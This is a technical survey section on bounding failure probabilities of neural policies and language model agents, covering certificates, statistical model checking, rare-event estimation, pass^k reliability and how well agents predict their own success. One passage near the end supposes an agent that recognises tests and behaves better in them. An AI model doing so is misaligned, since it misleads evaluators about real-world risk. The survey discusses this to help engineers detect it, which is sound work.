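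The algorithm completed 16 of the 32 instances. With four blocks and 16 neurons per layer, it took 18 seconds to bound one policy's failure probability between 0.37 and 0.41. With 64 neurons per layer, it took about two hours to bound a different policy's failure probability between 0.17 and 0.19. Ten of the unfinished runs ended with an interval from 0.1 to 1, which is too wide to be very informative.

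In ten of the 16 completed instances, the policy fails with probability 0.95 or more. The lowest upper bound among all 32 instances is 0.19. The experiments show that the method can identify bad policies and measure mediocre ones, but not that it can certify a failure probability as low as 0.01. This may be due to the policies rather than the method, since no sound algorithm can give a low upper bound for a policy that often fails.

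In eight instances the algorithm had to collect more than 10,000 paths for a single counterexample, and six of those ran out of time or memory. Policies with a filter that removes impossible actions were particularly hard, and nine of their 13 runs did not finish. The filter makes training easier but complicates the relation between the network's output and the action.

Of five general model checkers, including PRISM and Storm, only Storm solved any of the 32 instances. It solved one, in 180 seconds, while the new method took less than 80. Vinzent and colleagues had to translate the networks into the input languages of these tools, sometimes with rounded numbers. The comparison doesn't include COOL-MC, which needs no translation, so the result shows that translating the network works badly, but not that listing states would fail on all these tasks.

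### A function whose expected value falls

Another approach, which does not require following the runs, is to look for a function V that assigns a number to every state. V must be low at the start and high in the unsafe states, and its expected value must fall with every step. Such a function is a certificate, because its existence proves a bound on the success probability. The values of V along a run form a supermartingale, a random sequence whose expected next value is never above its current one, like a gambler's money in a game that favours the house.

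Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, state the conditions for a reach-avoid requirement. To prove a success probability of at least ρ, let M = 1/(1 − ρ). The function V must never be negative, and it must satisfy three conditions:

1. V is at most 1 in every start state.
2. V is at least M in every unsafe state.
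3. There is a fixed ε > 0 such that, in every state outside the goal where V is below M, the expected value of V after the next step is at most V − ε.

To see why this is enough, follow a run until it either reaches the goal or enters a state where V is at least M. The expected value of V starts at 1 or less and never rises, so at the end of this period it is still at most 1. If p is the probability that the run ends at M or above, those runs alone contribute at least p × M to the expected value. Hence p × M ≤ 1, and

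p ≤ 1/M = 1 − ρ

V must reach M for a run to enter an unsafe state, so the probability of failure before the goal is at most 1 − ρ. V also falls by at least ε per step on average and can't go below 0, so the expected number of steps is at most 1/ε. With probability 1, therefore, either the run reaches the goal or V reaches M. This shows, without assuming a time horizon, that the run reaches the goal safely with probability at least ρ.

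The courier's long route has a certificate for ρ = 0.92, which requires M = 12.5:

| State | V | Expected V after the next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| start | 1 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91 |
| corridor | 0.9 | 0.7 × 0 + 0.05 × 12.5 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.85 |
| damaged | 12.5 | not needed |
| delivered | 0 | not needed |

The expected value falls by 0.09 at start and by 0.05 in the corridor, so ε = 0.05 works. The courier delivers the parcel safely with probability at least 0.92, so the probability of damage is at most 0.08. Anyone can check the table by hand without knowing how its values were found.

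For the short route, the third condition at start requires 0.1 × V(damaged) + 0.1 × V(start) to be less than V(start). Since V(start) is at most 1, V(damaged) must be less than 9. A certificate for a success probability of 0.9 would need V(damaged) to be at least 10, so none exists.

### Learning a certificate and checking it everywhere

Nobody can write V as a table for a continuous system, so researchers train a second neural network to compute it. A learner adjusts this network until the three conditions hold at sampled states. A verifier then checks the conditions over the whole state space. If it finds states that violate them, the learner adds these to its samples and adjusts the network again.

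In the version by Badings and colleagues, the learner also adjusts the policy. The certificate then covers the adjusted policy, which is the one the engineer must deploy.

The verifier divides the state space into small cells. The first two conditions are fairly easy to check, because passing intervals through the certificate network gives bounds on V in each cell. The third condition also involves the policy and the system, and the verifier evaluates it only at the centre of each cell. The verifier then uses Lipschitz constants to extend the result to the rest of the cell. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by some distance changes the output by at most L times that distance.

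Let τ be the largest distance from the centre of a cell to any state in it, and let L_π, L_f and L_V be the constants of the policy, the system and the certificate. Moving from the centre to another state in the cell changes the state by at most τ and the action by at most L_π × τ. The next state then changes by at most L_f × (L_π + 1) × τ, and the value of V there by at most

τ × K, where K = L_V × L_f × (L_π + 1)

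The verifier therefore requires the expected next value at the centre to be below the lowest V in the cell by more than τ × K. With a difference of 0.3 and a K of 20, the cell passes only if τ is below 0.015. If a cell fails, the verifier splits it, unless the centre violates the original condition. In that case smaller cells can't help, and the certificate needs more training.

High success probabilities make this difficult, because V has to rise from 1 to M between the start states and the unsafe states. If these are two units apart, ρ = 0.99 requires a Lipschitz constant of at least 49.5, and ρ = 0.999999 requires about 500,000, so the cells would have to be tiny. Badings and colleagues solve this by training the network to compute the logarithm of V and adapting the third condition accordingly. The logarithm has to rise only from 0 to about 13.8 for ρ = 0.999999, so the minimum constant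 is 6.9. They also found a way to compute tighter Lipschitz constants for the networks.

With both improvements, they certified a success probability of 99.9999% on all four of their systems with two state variables, in 42 to 175 seconds on average. Without them, the same program certified 99.9% on the easiest system and 80% on two others, and could not certify any success probability on the fourth. The policies and certificates had three hidden layers of 128 neurons each.

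Even with these improvements, verification gets harder as the number of state variables grows. If the program cuts each variable into 1,000 intervals, two variables give a million cells and four give a trillion. With three variables, Badings and colleagues certified success probabilities of 99.9999% on one system and 99.99% on the other, both in less than ten minutes on average. With four variables, they certified 99.99% within 90 minutes, but only in five of ten attempts.

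### Results from 2025 and 2026

Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, work with systems that change continuously in time, such as an aircraft in turbulence. For these systems, the third condition requires the expected rate of change of V to be negative. They also build the check into the training. For each cell, the program computes the worst possible violation of each condition and adds up these violations. Training tries to reduce the sum to zero. If it succeeds, the certificate is valid and needs no separate verifier.

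To test how far the method scales, they used an artificial system with linear dynamics and random disturbances, which they could extend to any number of variables. The table shows the effort needed to certify a success probability of 95%.

| State variables | Cells | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

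A 2025 method by Neustroev and colleagues needed 92,911 cells for the two-variable system and ran out of memory with three. Kong and colleagues improved on this, but adding another variable would probably take weeks. Their harder examples, in which they trained a neural controller together with its certificate, had no more than three variables. The largest was a model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft changing from near-hover to forward flight. Certifying a 95% success probability for it took 23 hours, although the controller succeeded in every simulated run.

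For larger systems, they replace the cells with random samples. The program adjusts the last layer of the certificate network until the conditions hold at all N sampled states. If

N ≥ 2 × (ln(1/δ) + d) / ε

where d is the number of adjustable weights, then with confidence 1 − δ the conditions hold everywhere except in a region with a share of at most ε of the sampling distribution. (This ε is unrelated to the one in the third condition.) The number of state variables doesn't appear in the formula. With a million samples, a system with ten variables took 94 seconds, and the conditions held outside a region of at most 0.013%, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹.

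The reported success probability for this system, 0.999994, is not a sound bound because it depends on the conditions also holding in the remaining 0.013%, which nobody has checked. Even a small region can matter a lot if many runs pass through it, as they would through a doorway. The samples are still a useful test. In every case where Kong and colleagues tried to use the pre-trained certificates without adjusting the last layer, at least one sample violated the conditions.

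*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proposes getting the certificate from ordinary reinforcement learning. Many training methods already estimate a value function, the expected sum of future rewards with later rewards counting less. If the agent gets a reward of 1 for every step it spends in the goal, the value rises on average as the agent gets closer. Subtracting the value from its maximum gives a function that falls on average, as a certificate must.

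For example, a courier on the short route will eventually either deliver or damage the parcel. If both outcomes then earn a reward of 1 per step, and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the value is 10 once the run has ended and about 8.9 at start. The certificate is therefore 0 once the run has ended and 1.1 at start. One step after start, the certificate's expected value is 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.11, well below 1.1.

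But this proves only that the run ends. The theorem covers only requirements that the policy meets with probability 1, so it can't certify the courier's 0.9. Abate and colleagues tested it on small grid worlds, where they could solve for the value function exactly and compare the results with PRISM. They haven't yet shown that it works with an estimated value function on a continuous system.

If a motor wears out or a new disturbance appears, a certificate's third condition may fail in some states, which invalidates the guarantee. *VeRecycle* (2025) examines how much of the guarantee an engineer can recover after such a change without starting over.

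### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Type of system | Horizon | Kind of bound | Largest case solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| boxes with an MDP | continuous states, random faults | limited | upper bound on failure | 4 variables, 7 steps, 3 layers of 64 neurons |
| groups with an interval MDP | continuous states, randomised policy | limited | upper bound on failure | 7 steps for the cars, 20 for the ball, 2 layers of up to 64 |
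| predicate abstraction | whole-number states, random outcomes | unlimited | lower and upper bound on failure | 8-tile puzzle, 2 layers of 64 |
| certificate, separate steps | continuous states, random disturbances | unlimited | lower bound on success | 3 variables reliably, 4 in half the attempts, 3 layers of 128 |
| certificate, continuous time | continuous states, random disturbances | unlimited | lower bound on success | 5 variables with simple dynamics, 3 with a trained controller |
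| certificate checked on samples | continuous states, random disturbances | unlimited | none that is sound | 10 variables |

An engineer can rule out most of the rows in the table by looking at the system. A courier whose state is a place and a whole number of kilograms suits predicate abstraction, and a balancing robot with three continuous variables suits a certificate. The drone with six variables is beyond every sound result in the table, unless the engineer can split its controller into parts that don't affect one another. The largest of these networks has about 33,000 weights, compared with billions in a language model.

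The methods also differ in what a failed attempt means. If predicate abstraction returns a real counterexample, the policy breaks the limit and needs more training. If the search for a certificate fails, the policy may be unsafe, but the cells may also be too large or the certificate network too small. Before trying smaller cells, the engineer should simulate a few thousand runs. If 5% of them fail, looking for a certificate of 99% success is pointless.

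## Estimating success by running the agent

The methods described so far need a model of the environment, and most also need a small network. An agent that uses a large language model to answer customers' emails usually meets neither requirement. An engineer can still run it many times in a test environment and count how often it succeeds or causes harm. Statistical model checking turns these counts into bounds on the probability of each outcome, with a stated confidence. It treats the agent as a black box, and the number of runs it needs doesn't depend on the number of states.

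Every run has to end, so the engineer sets a maximum number of steps. A bound on harm then covers only harm within that many steps.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose an engineer makes k independent runs, and the agent fails with true probability p. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the observed failure rate exceeds p by ε or more is at most e^(−2kε²), and the same limit applies to falling short of p by ε or more. If the two chances together may be at most δ, the engineer needs

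k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, this gives ln(40)/0.0002, or 18,445 runs. An error of 0.001 takes a hundred times as many.

The formula holds for every p, but it requires more runs than necessary. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) advise against using it to estimate probabilities, because the Clopper-Pearson interval, used earlier for the courier's log, needs at most 9,701 runs for the same accuracy.

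The difference is much larger when the agent never fails in the test. An agent with failure probability p gets through k runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)^k. This drops to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k) ≈ 3/k

so 300 clean runs support only the claim that the failure probability is below about 0.01.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Runs by Hoeffding | Runs by Clopper-Pearson |
| --- | --- | --- |
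| the estimate is within 0.01 of the true value | 18,445 | at most 9,701 |
| failure probability below 0.01, after no failures | 14,979 | 299 |
| failure probability below 0.0001, after no failures | about 150 million | about 30,000 |

The last two rows use one-sided bounds because only the upper limit matters there. A single failure in 30,000 runs raises the upper limit to about 0.00016. An engineer who wants to tolerate one failure and still claim an upper limit of 0.0001 needs to plan about 47,000 runs from the start.

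Average losses are harder to bound than probabilities. Suppose an agent loses €1,000 in one run out of 1,000 and nothing in the others, an average loss of €1 per run. There is a 61% chance that 500 test runs will show no loss, in which case the usual confidence interval, based on the normal distribution, runs from zero to zero. Budde and colleagues tried this interval on a model with the same structure, and it contained the true average only about 39% of the time instead of 95%. The sound alternatives require a known maximum loss per run.

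### Stopping early

Fixing the number of runs in advance wastes runs if the agent is clearly good or clearly bad. Wald's sequential probability ratio test instead checks after every run whether the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject the agent. The engineer chooses an acceptable failure probability p₀ and a higher, unacceptable one p₁. The test keeps a running total that starts at zero. In the form given in *Differentially Private Algorithms for Statistical Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), a failure adds ln(p₁/p₀) to the total, and a clean run adds ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), which is negative. The test rejects the agent when the total reaches ln((1 − β)/α) and accepts it when the total falls to ln(β/(1 − α)), where α is the permitted chance of rejecting an agent whose failure probability is p₀, and β is the permitted chance of accepting one whose failure probability is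 p₁.

For the courier's damage limit of 0.08, the engineer might choose p₀ = 0.04, p₁ = 0.08 and a 5% rate for both errors. The test then stops when the running total reaches +2.94 or −2.94. A damaged parcel adds 0.69, and an intact one subtracts 0.043. A courier that damages nothing passes after 70 runs, and each damaged parcel must be offset by about 16 more intact ones. On average, the test takes about 200 runs if the true probability is 0.04 and about 160 if it is 0.08. A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error rates needs about 370. According to *SReach* (2014), which describes a model checker that uses this test, no other sequential test needs fewer runs on average.

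*Statistical Model Checking* (2010), an overview of the field, calls the range between p₀ and p₁ the indifference region, where either verdict is acceptable. The courier's long route falls in this region, with a true damage probability of 0.067. It meets the limit but would pass the test only about a quarter of the time. Moving p₀ closer to 0.08 would make it pass more often, but the test would need more runs. For a safety requirement, p₁ should be the limit itself, because if the limit were in the middle of the region, agents that slightly exceed it would often pass.

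The engineer must fix the stopping rule before the first run. If they keep recomputing an ordinary confidence interval and stop once it looks good, the interval no longer has its stated confidence. Kueffner and colleagues show that, for common types of interval, some stopping rules make the final interval miss the true value with probability 1. Budde and colleagues found ten tools with a sequential mode for estimating probabilities, and only two of them used a provably sound method by default.

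### Failures too rare to count

An agent that fails once in a million runs and makes a million runs a day will fail about once a day. Showing that its failure probability is at most one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. Researchers have tried four ways to avoid needing so many runs.

Importance sampling runs an altered agent that fails more often, then corrects for the alteration by weighting each failing run by its probability under the original agent divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose harm requires two bad choices, each with probability 0.001, so that it happens once in a million runs. If the altered agent makes each bad choice with probability 0.5, a quarter of its runs end in harm, and each of these has weight (0.001/0.5)² = 0.000004. The average over all runs is 0.25 × 0.000004 = 0.000001, which is the original agent's probability of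 harm.

For the average to be right in general, the altered agent must be able to produce every harmful run that the original can. Even then, a test can miss much of the risk. Suppose the original agent has a second way to cause harm, also with probability one in a million, and the alteration makes it a thousand times rarer. The engineer will almost certainly never see it and will report half the true risk.

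A sound bound therefore requires a proven maximum for the weights. If the two bad choices are the only way to cause harm, no run counts as more than 0.000004, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the error to 0.00000017 after 1,000 runs. But for a language model, the weight of a run is a product with one factor for each token, so any maximum one can prove is usually far too large to be useful.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested importance sampling on five open models and 313 harmful requests. They made harmful replies more likely by adding a vector to each model's internal activations. Their estimates agreed with counts from 10,000 ordinary replies per request and used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Those counts are a weak reference for the rarest harms, because a request that produces a harmful reply with probability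 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of producing none in 10,000 replies.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, went further, to events as rare as one in a billion. They altered the model's weights by training, and chose events whose true probabilities they could estimate independently, such as the appearance of particular tokens. On GPT-2 Small, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of repeated estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were within a factor of about 16 of the true value, averaged over the events. For the token events in this range, the method was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training. An estimate within a factor of 16 is useful where ordinary sampling would almost always return zero, but this error was measured on one small model and may not hold for other models.

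Splitting divides the path to a failure into milestones and starts new runs from each milestone reached. Suppose there are three milestones, the last being the failure itself, and the agent has a 0.01 probability of reaching the first from the start and each later one from the one before. An engineer makes 1,000 runs from the start and 1,000 from each of the first two milestones. If about ten runs in each group reach the next milestone, the estimated failure probability is 0.01³, or one in a million. If reaching a milestone always leaves the agent and its environment in the same state, the runs can also give a sound upper bound on that probability. Dividing the allowed 5% chance of error among the groups gives an upper limit of about 0.019 for each, and the product of these limits is about 0.000007. Using all 3,000 runs from the start and seeing no failures would give an upper limit of only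 0.001.

For a language model agent, two runs that reach the same milestone have different transcripts, so this calculation doesn't apply. The new runs also share the earlier steps of the runs they came from, so they aren't independent. The engineer must find milestones and be able to save and restore the whole environment. Yang and colleagues point out that an outcome such as deleting important data doesn't provide a useful score for partial runs.

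*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a method similar to splitting. The method draws all its samples from the original model, requires no training, and regularly shifts sampling effort to the partly written replies that seem most likely to end in the rare event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies splitting to the model's internal activations instead, because text can't be varied gradually.

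Searching for failures, for example by optimising prompts until the agent misbehaves, can prove that an agent can fail, but it gives no upper bound on how often the agent will fail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice and miss others entirely. If the search finds a harmful reply and the engineer can compute its probability, that probability is a sound lower bound on the chance of a harmful reply to that prompt.

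### Extrapolating from the worst test cases

A fourth approach, from Jones and colleagues, predicts the worst cases in a large deployment from those in a small test. For each test query, they measure the elicitation probability p, the chance that a reply shows the unwanted behaviour. They then compute the score −ln(−ln p) and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare such queries are. Extending the line predicts the highest score in a larger set of queries.

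Suppose the worst of 100 queries has p = 0.001, or 10⁻³, and the worst of 1,000 has p = 0.01, or 10⁻². The magnitude of the exponent has shrunk by a third, and the line predicts that it will shrink by a third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries would then have p = 10^(−1.33), or about 0.05, and the worst of 100,000 would have p of about 0.13.

In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each query, they measured the probability that four Claude 3 and 3.5 models would give a specific harmful answer. They then used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time.

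The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same predictions, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The method is therefore useful for deciding where to test more, but risky as the sole basis for a release. It gives no sound bound, because the straight line may not continue beyond the test data.

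### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A company that runs an agent on the same kind of task every day needs to know how likely the agent is to succeed many times in a row. The courier delivers an intact parcel by the long route with probability 0.933, but does so 20 times in a row with probability 0.933²⁰, or about 0.25.

Benchmarks for language model agents use two measures for repeated runs. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k do. To estimate pass^k for a task from n recorded runs with c successes, *WRIT* (2026) uses the share of all groups of k runs that contain only successes:

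C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With four successes in five runs, pass^3 is 4/10 = 0.4, while pass@3 is 1 because every group of three contains a success. Simply cubing the success rate of 0.8 would give 0.51, which overstates the reliability on average.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 14 language models 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of single runs and completed 47.53% of the tasks all 20 times. For Kimi-K3, the figures were 57.37% and 17.60%. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89.35% of the tasks at least once but only 10.93% every time.

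If Opus 5 had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would complete only 0.03% of them 20 times in a row, so its successes must be concentrated on certain tasks. This helps an owner who can identify those tasks and give the agent only those. Kimi-K3's failures are harder to avoid because they are spread over many more tasks that it sometimes completes. Even 20 successes in 20 runs of a particular task support only a failure probability below 0.14, so the 47.53% figure does not establish that Opus 5 has mastered that share of tasks.

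Similar gaps appear in programming. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that many models' scores fall to between a third and a half of their value when all three attempts must succeed instead of one. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), Opus 5 scored 96.5% when at least one of three attempts had to succeed and 77.1% when all three did, though on only 17 tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) notes that benchmarks for computer-use agents mostly report single runs, which can't reveal such a gap.

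For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task in two benchmarks. They set the sampling temperature to zero where possible, which should make a model pick the most likely token every time. The results still varied, since rounding errors and server load can change a model's output. All the models were only modestly consistent, and smaller ones were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The choice of measure depends on the use, since pass@k suits a programmer who can check several attempts and keep a good one, but not an agent that sends payments without supervision.

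### Errors that more runs don't remove

All the bounds above assume independent runs. If one run changes a database record, the next run is a different task. Li and colleagues prevent this by resetting the environment and giving each attempt its own session. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that such dependence between runs often makes pass^k differ from the single-run success rate raised to the power k.

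Repeated runs on the same tasks also add less information about new tasks than runs on different tasks would. Li and colleagues made 10,140 runs with each model. If these were independent, the standard error for Opus 5 would be 0.47 percentage points. They compute it across tasks and get 1.91 points, about what 600 independent runs would give. In the same way, 300 runs without a failure could come from 15 tasks run 20 times each. That is a sample of only 15 tasks, so the agent could still regularly fail on up to 18% of all tasks.

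The test tasks may also differ from real tasks. If 2% of real tasks belong to a type that the test omits, and the agent fails on half of them, those failures alone contribute 0.01 to its overall failure probability. The prediction method of Jones and colleagues assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, though they acknowledge that attackers adapt and users find new applications. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording of a query can change the probability of a harmful reply by several powers of ten. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, most models handled simulated tool failures well, but many did worse when the same instruction was phrased differently.

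Graders make mistakes too. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong reference answers. Measured accuracy rose markedly without the faulty tasks. When failures are rare, even a very good grader can be too unreliable. Angell and colleagues had a language model judge 10,000 replies to each request, and it flagged at least one as harmful for 74.0% of the requests to Llama-3.1-8B. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one for 63% of requests even if every reply were harmless. For Olmo-3-7B, the judge flagged at least one reply for only 17.9% of requests, so it can have wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of that model's replies. False alarms could be more common for another model's replies.

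Missed failures are more dangerous because they make an agent look safer than it is. If the grader detects only half of the failures, 30,000 runs with no detected failure support an upper limit of 0.0002 on the failure probability, instead of 0.0001. Checking the final state of the database is more reliable than reading the agent's closing message, since Li and colleagues saw many failed runs that ended normally after valid changes to the data.

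Finally, a language model agent might recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. Let r be the share of test runs that it recognises, b its failure probability in those runs and a its failure probability in all others, including real use. The test then measures

r × b + (1 − r) × a

Suppose the agent fails in one real run in 1,000, but recognises 90% of the tests and never fails in those. Its measured failure probability is then 0.0001, a tenth of the true value, and more runs make this estimate more precise without correcting the error. If the engineer sees no failures in 30,000 runs, only the 3,000 unrecognised ones are evidence about real use, so the upper limit on the failure probability is 0.001. If the agent recognises every test, the runs provide no upper limit.

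In practice, nobody knows r. Engineers can try to reduce it by building tests from copies of real tasks, with realistic names, histories and delays. This partly conflicts with the need for independent runs, because a freshly reset environment with invented customers may reveal the test. Engineers can also compare the test results with a period of supervised real use, in which a person approves every irreversible action. If the agent attempts harmful actions clearly more often in real use, the test underestimated the risk, whether because the agent recognised the test or because the tasks differed. Similar rates are reassuring only if the agent doesn't treat the supervised use as another test.

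## Checking the agent's own estimates of success and danger

Before it sets out, a courier agent might report that the rival is probably away, that it will therefore take the long route, and that it expects to deliver the parcel with probability 0.95. An owner who relies on this report needs to check separately whether the agent delivers as often as it predicts, whether its belief about the rival follows from what it observed, and whether its choice of route follows from that belief. A courier that ignores every warning can still predict its overall success rate correctly, and one with a false belief can still pick the route that would be best if the belief were true.

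### Calibration and the Brier score

An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the outcomes, so that it succeeds in 80% of the runs for which it states 0.8. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a collection of metrics, gives the usual way to measure this. One sorts N runs into bins by stated probability and computes the expected calibration error

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

where n_b is the number of runs in bin b, ȳ_b the share of them that succeeded, and c̄_b their average stated probability.

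Calibration alone is a weak requirement. A courier that takes each route half the time and always states 0.911 is calibrated, because 0.911 is the average of the routes' success probabilities, 0.889 and 0.933. But its statements don't help distinguish successful deliveries from failed ones. This ability is called discrimination and is commonly measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful run had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

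The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated probability and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so lower is better. If the true success probability is p, the expected score is

(c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on c, so an agent gets the best expected score by stating p. With the plain distance |c − y|, an agent can do better by stating something other than p. If p = 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an average distance of 0.42, while stating 1 gives 0.3.

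The Brier score barely penalizes an agent for understating the probability of a rare harm. If an agent causes harm in one run out of 100 but states a probability of 0.001, its expected score is only 0.000081 worse than if it had stated 0.01. A better check is to add up the stated probabilities and compare the sum with the number of harmful runs. Over 3,000 runs, this agent's stated probabilities add up to three harmful runs, but about 30 occur.

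### How well language models predict their own success

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 programming tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. A second agent built on the same model estimated the probability of success before the attempt, after seeing the finished code, or after seeing the code and being told to look for bugs in it.

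| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Lowest Brier score of the three methods | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Brier score for always stating the true rate | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

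The last row, calculated as p(1 − p), is the strongest evidence against the three methods. Predicting a model's average success rate for every task would have been more accurate than any of them. The methods were also poor at separating successes from failures, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.64. Estimates made before the attempt did this slightly better than those made after it, but with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

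Asking Claude during the attempt didn't help much either. Its average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell more in the runs that succeeded (46 points) than in those that failed (38 points).

Other experiments also found overconfidence. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks, and all were overconfident. On longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they progressed. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, tested predictions on command-line tasks. On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and two models with nine billion parameters overestimated theirs by 22 and 38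 points. One of these, Qwen3.5-9B, gave itself an 88% chance on a task that it failed in all 32 attempts. GLM-5.2 gave itself the same 88% and succeeded in 26 of 32, so the accuracy of a given estimate can depend heavily on which model made it.

The newest models still make large errors when forecasting their own results on long tasks. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), models read the logs of their own engineering runs and forecast their scores on hidden test cases. Every model's forecasts were too high on average, by amounts ranging from 13 points (Beam 1.0) to 40 points (Gemini 4 Argon).

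Not all agents are overconfident, however. *rTaste* (2026) had agents design experiments and forecast the results. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave probabilities that were too low, while GPT-6 Astra and several others gave probabilities that were too high. The agents' Brier score was 0.192, better than the 0.240 from using past rates of such results. But a model that read only the written plans did about as well as the agents that had designed the experiments, so there is no sign that agents know anything about their own chances beyond what the plans show.

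### Correcting the estimates

If an agent's estimates are consistently too high, an engineer can correct them with a curve fitted to past results. Kaddour and colleagues used this method to reduce GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the search for bugs. A rising curve keeps the runs in the same order, so it can't improve discrimination. If an agent can't tell hard tasks from easy ones, its corrected estimates will be nearly the same for every task.

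*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained the agent itself to estimate its chance of success. The agent, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B, stated a confidence c at every step of a simulated household task. Its reward included 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 if the whole run later succeeded. Training lowered the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering the success rate. The agent mostly learned which tasks it would fail, and telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task remained harder.

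Hathidara also found that testing confidence at every step can be misleading. In recorded household runs, a predictor that used only the step number and output length reached an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.681 for the trained agent's confidence. A fair test therefore compares attempts at the same task and the same step.

### Updating a belief about the rival

A well-calibrated courier may still misjudge the rival. Suppose that the rival either always interferes or never does, and the courier doesn't know which. Let q be the courier's belief that the rival interferes. As computed earlier, the long route succeeds with probability 0.933 if the rival stays away. If the rival interferes, the same equation gives 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.833, so overall the route succeeds with probability

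0.933 − 0.1q

The short route succeeds with probability 0.889 in either case, so the courier should take the long route when q is below 0.444 and the short route when q is above 0.444.

A sensor at the start sounds a warning in 80% of hostile cases and in 10% of calm ones. If q is 0.2 at first, Bayes' rule gives

P(hostile | warning) = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.16 / 0.24 ≈ 0.667

P(hostile | silence) = (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.04 / 0.76 ≈ 0.053

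The courier should take the short route after a warning and the long route otherwise. The warning sounds in 24% of cases, so the courier succeeds with probability 0.24 × 0.889 + 0.76 × 0.928 ≈ 0.919. Without the sensor, it would always take the long route and succeed with probability 0.913.

This is the best the courier can do, but it still damages the parcel with probability 0.081, just over the limit of 0.08. An agent can therefore reason well about a threat and still fail to meet the requirement.

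### Why exact answers become hard to compute

In this example the belief affects only one decision. Suppose instead that the courier makes many deliveries and the same rival stays in the building. Then every step in the corridor is evidence about whether the rival is hostile. Each step the courier has to wait there multiplies the odds of hostility by 0.4/0.25 = 1.6, a damaged parcel multiplies them by 2, and a delivery multiplies them by about 0.71. Starting from q = 0.2, a parcel damaged on the first step raises q to 0.333, and one damaged after two steps of waiting raises it to 0.561.

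To check such a courier against the best possible behaviour, a program can treat the courier's place and belief together as the state. But new evidence can keep producing new beliefs, so there may be infinitely many states. A limit of 20 corridor steps, with three possible results per step, still allows about 3.5 billion histories. If the rival never changes, only the number of times each result occurs matters, which leaves 231 combinations. If the rival can come and go, the order of results matters too, so the program can't group histories by these counts alone.

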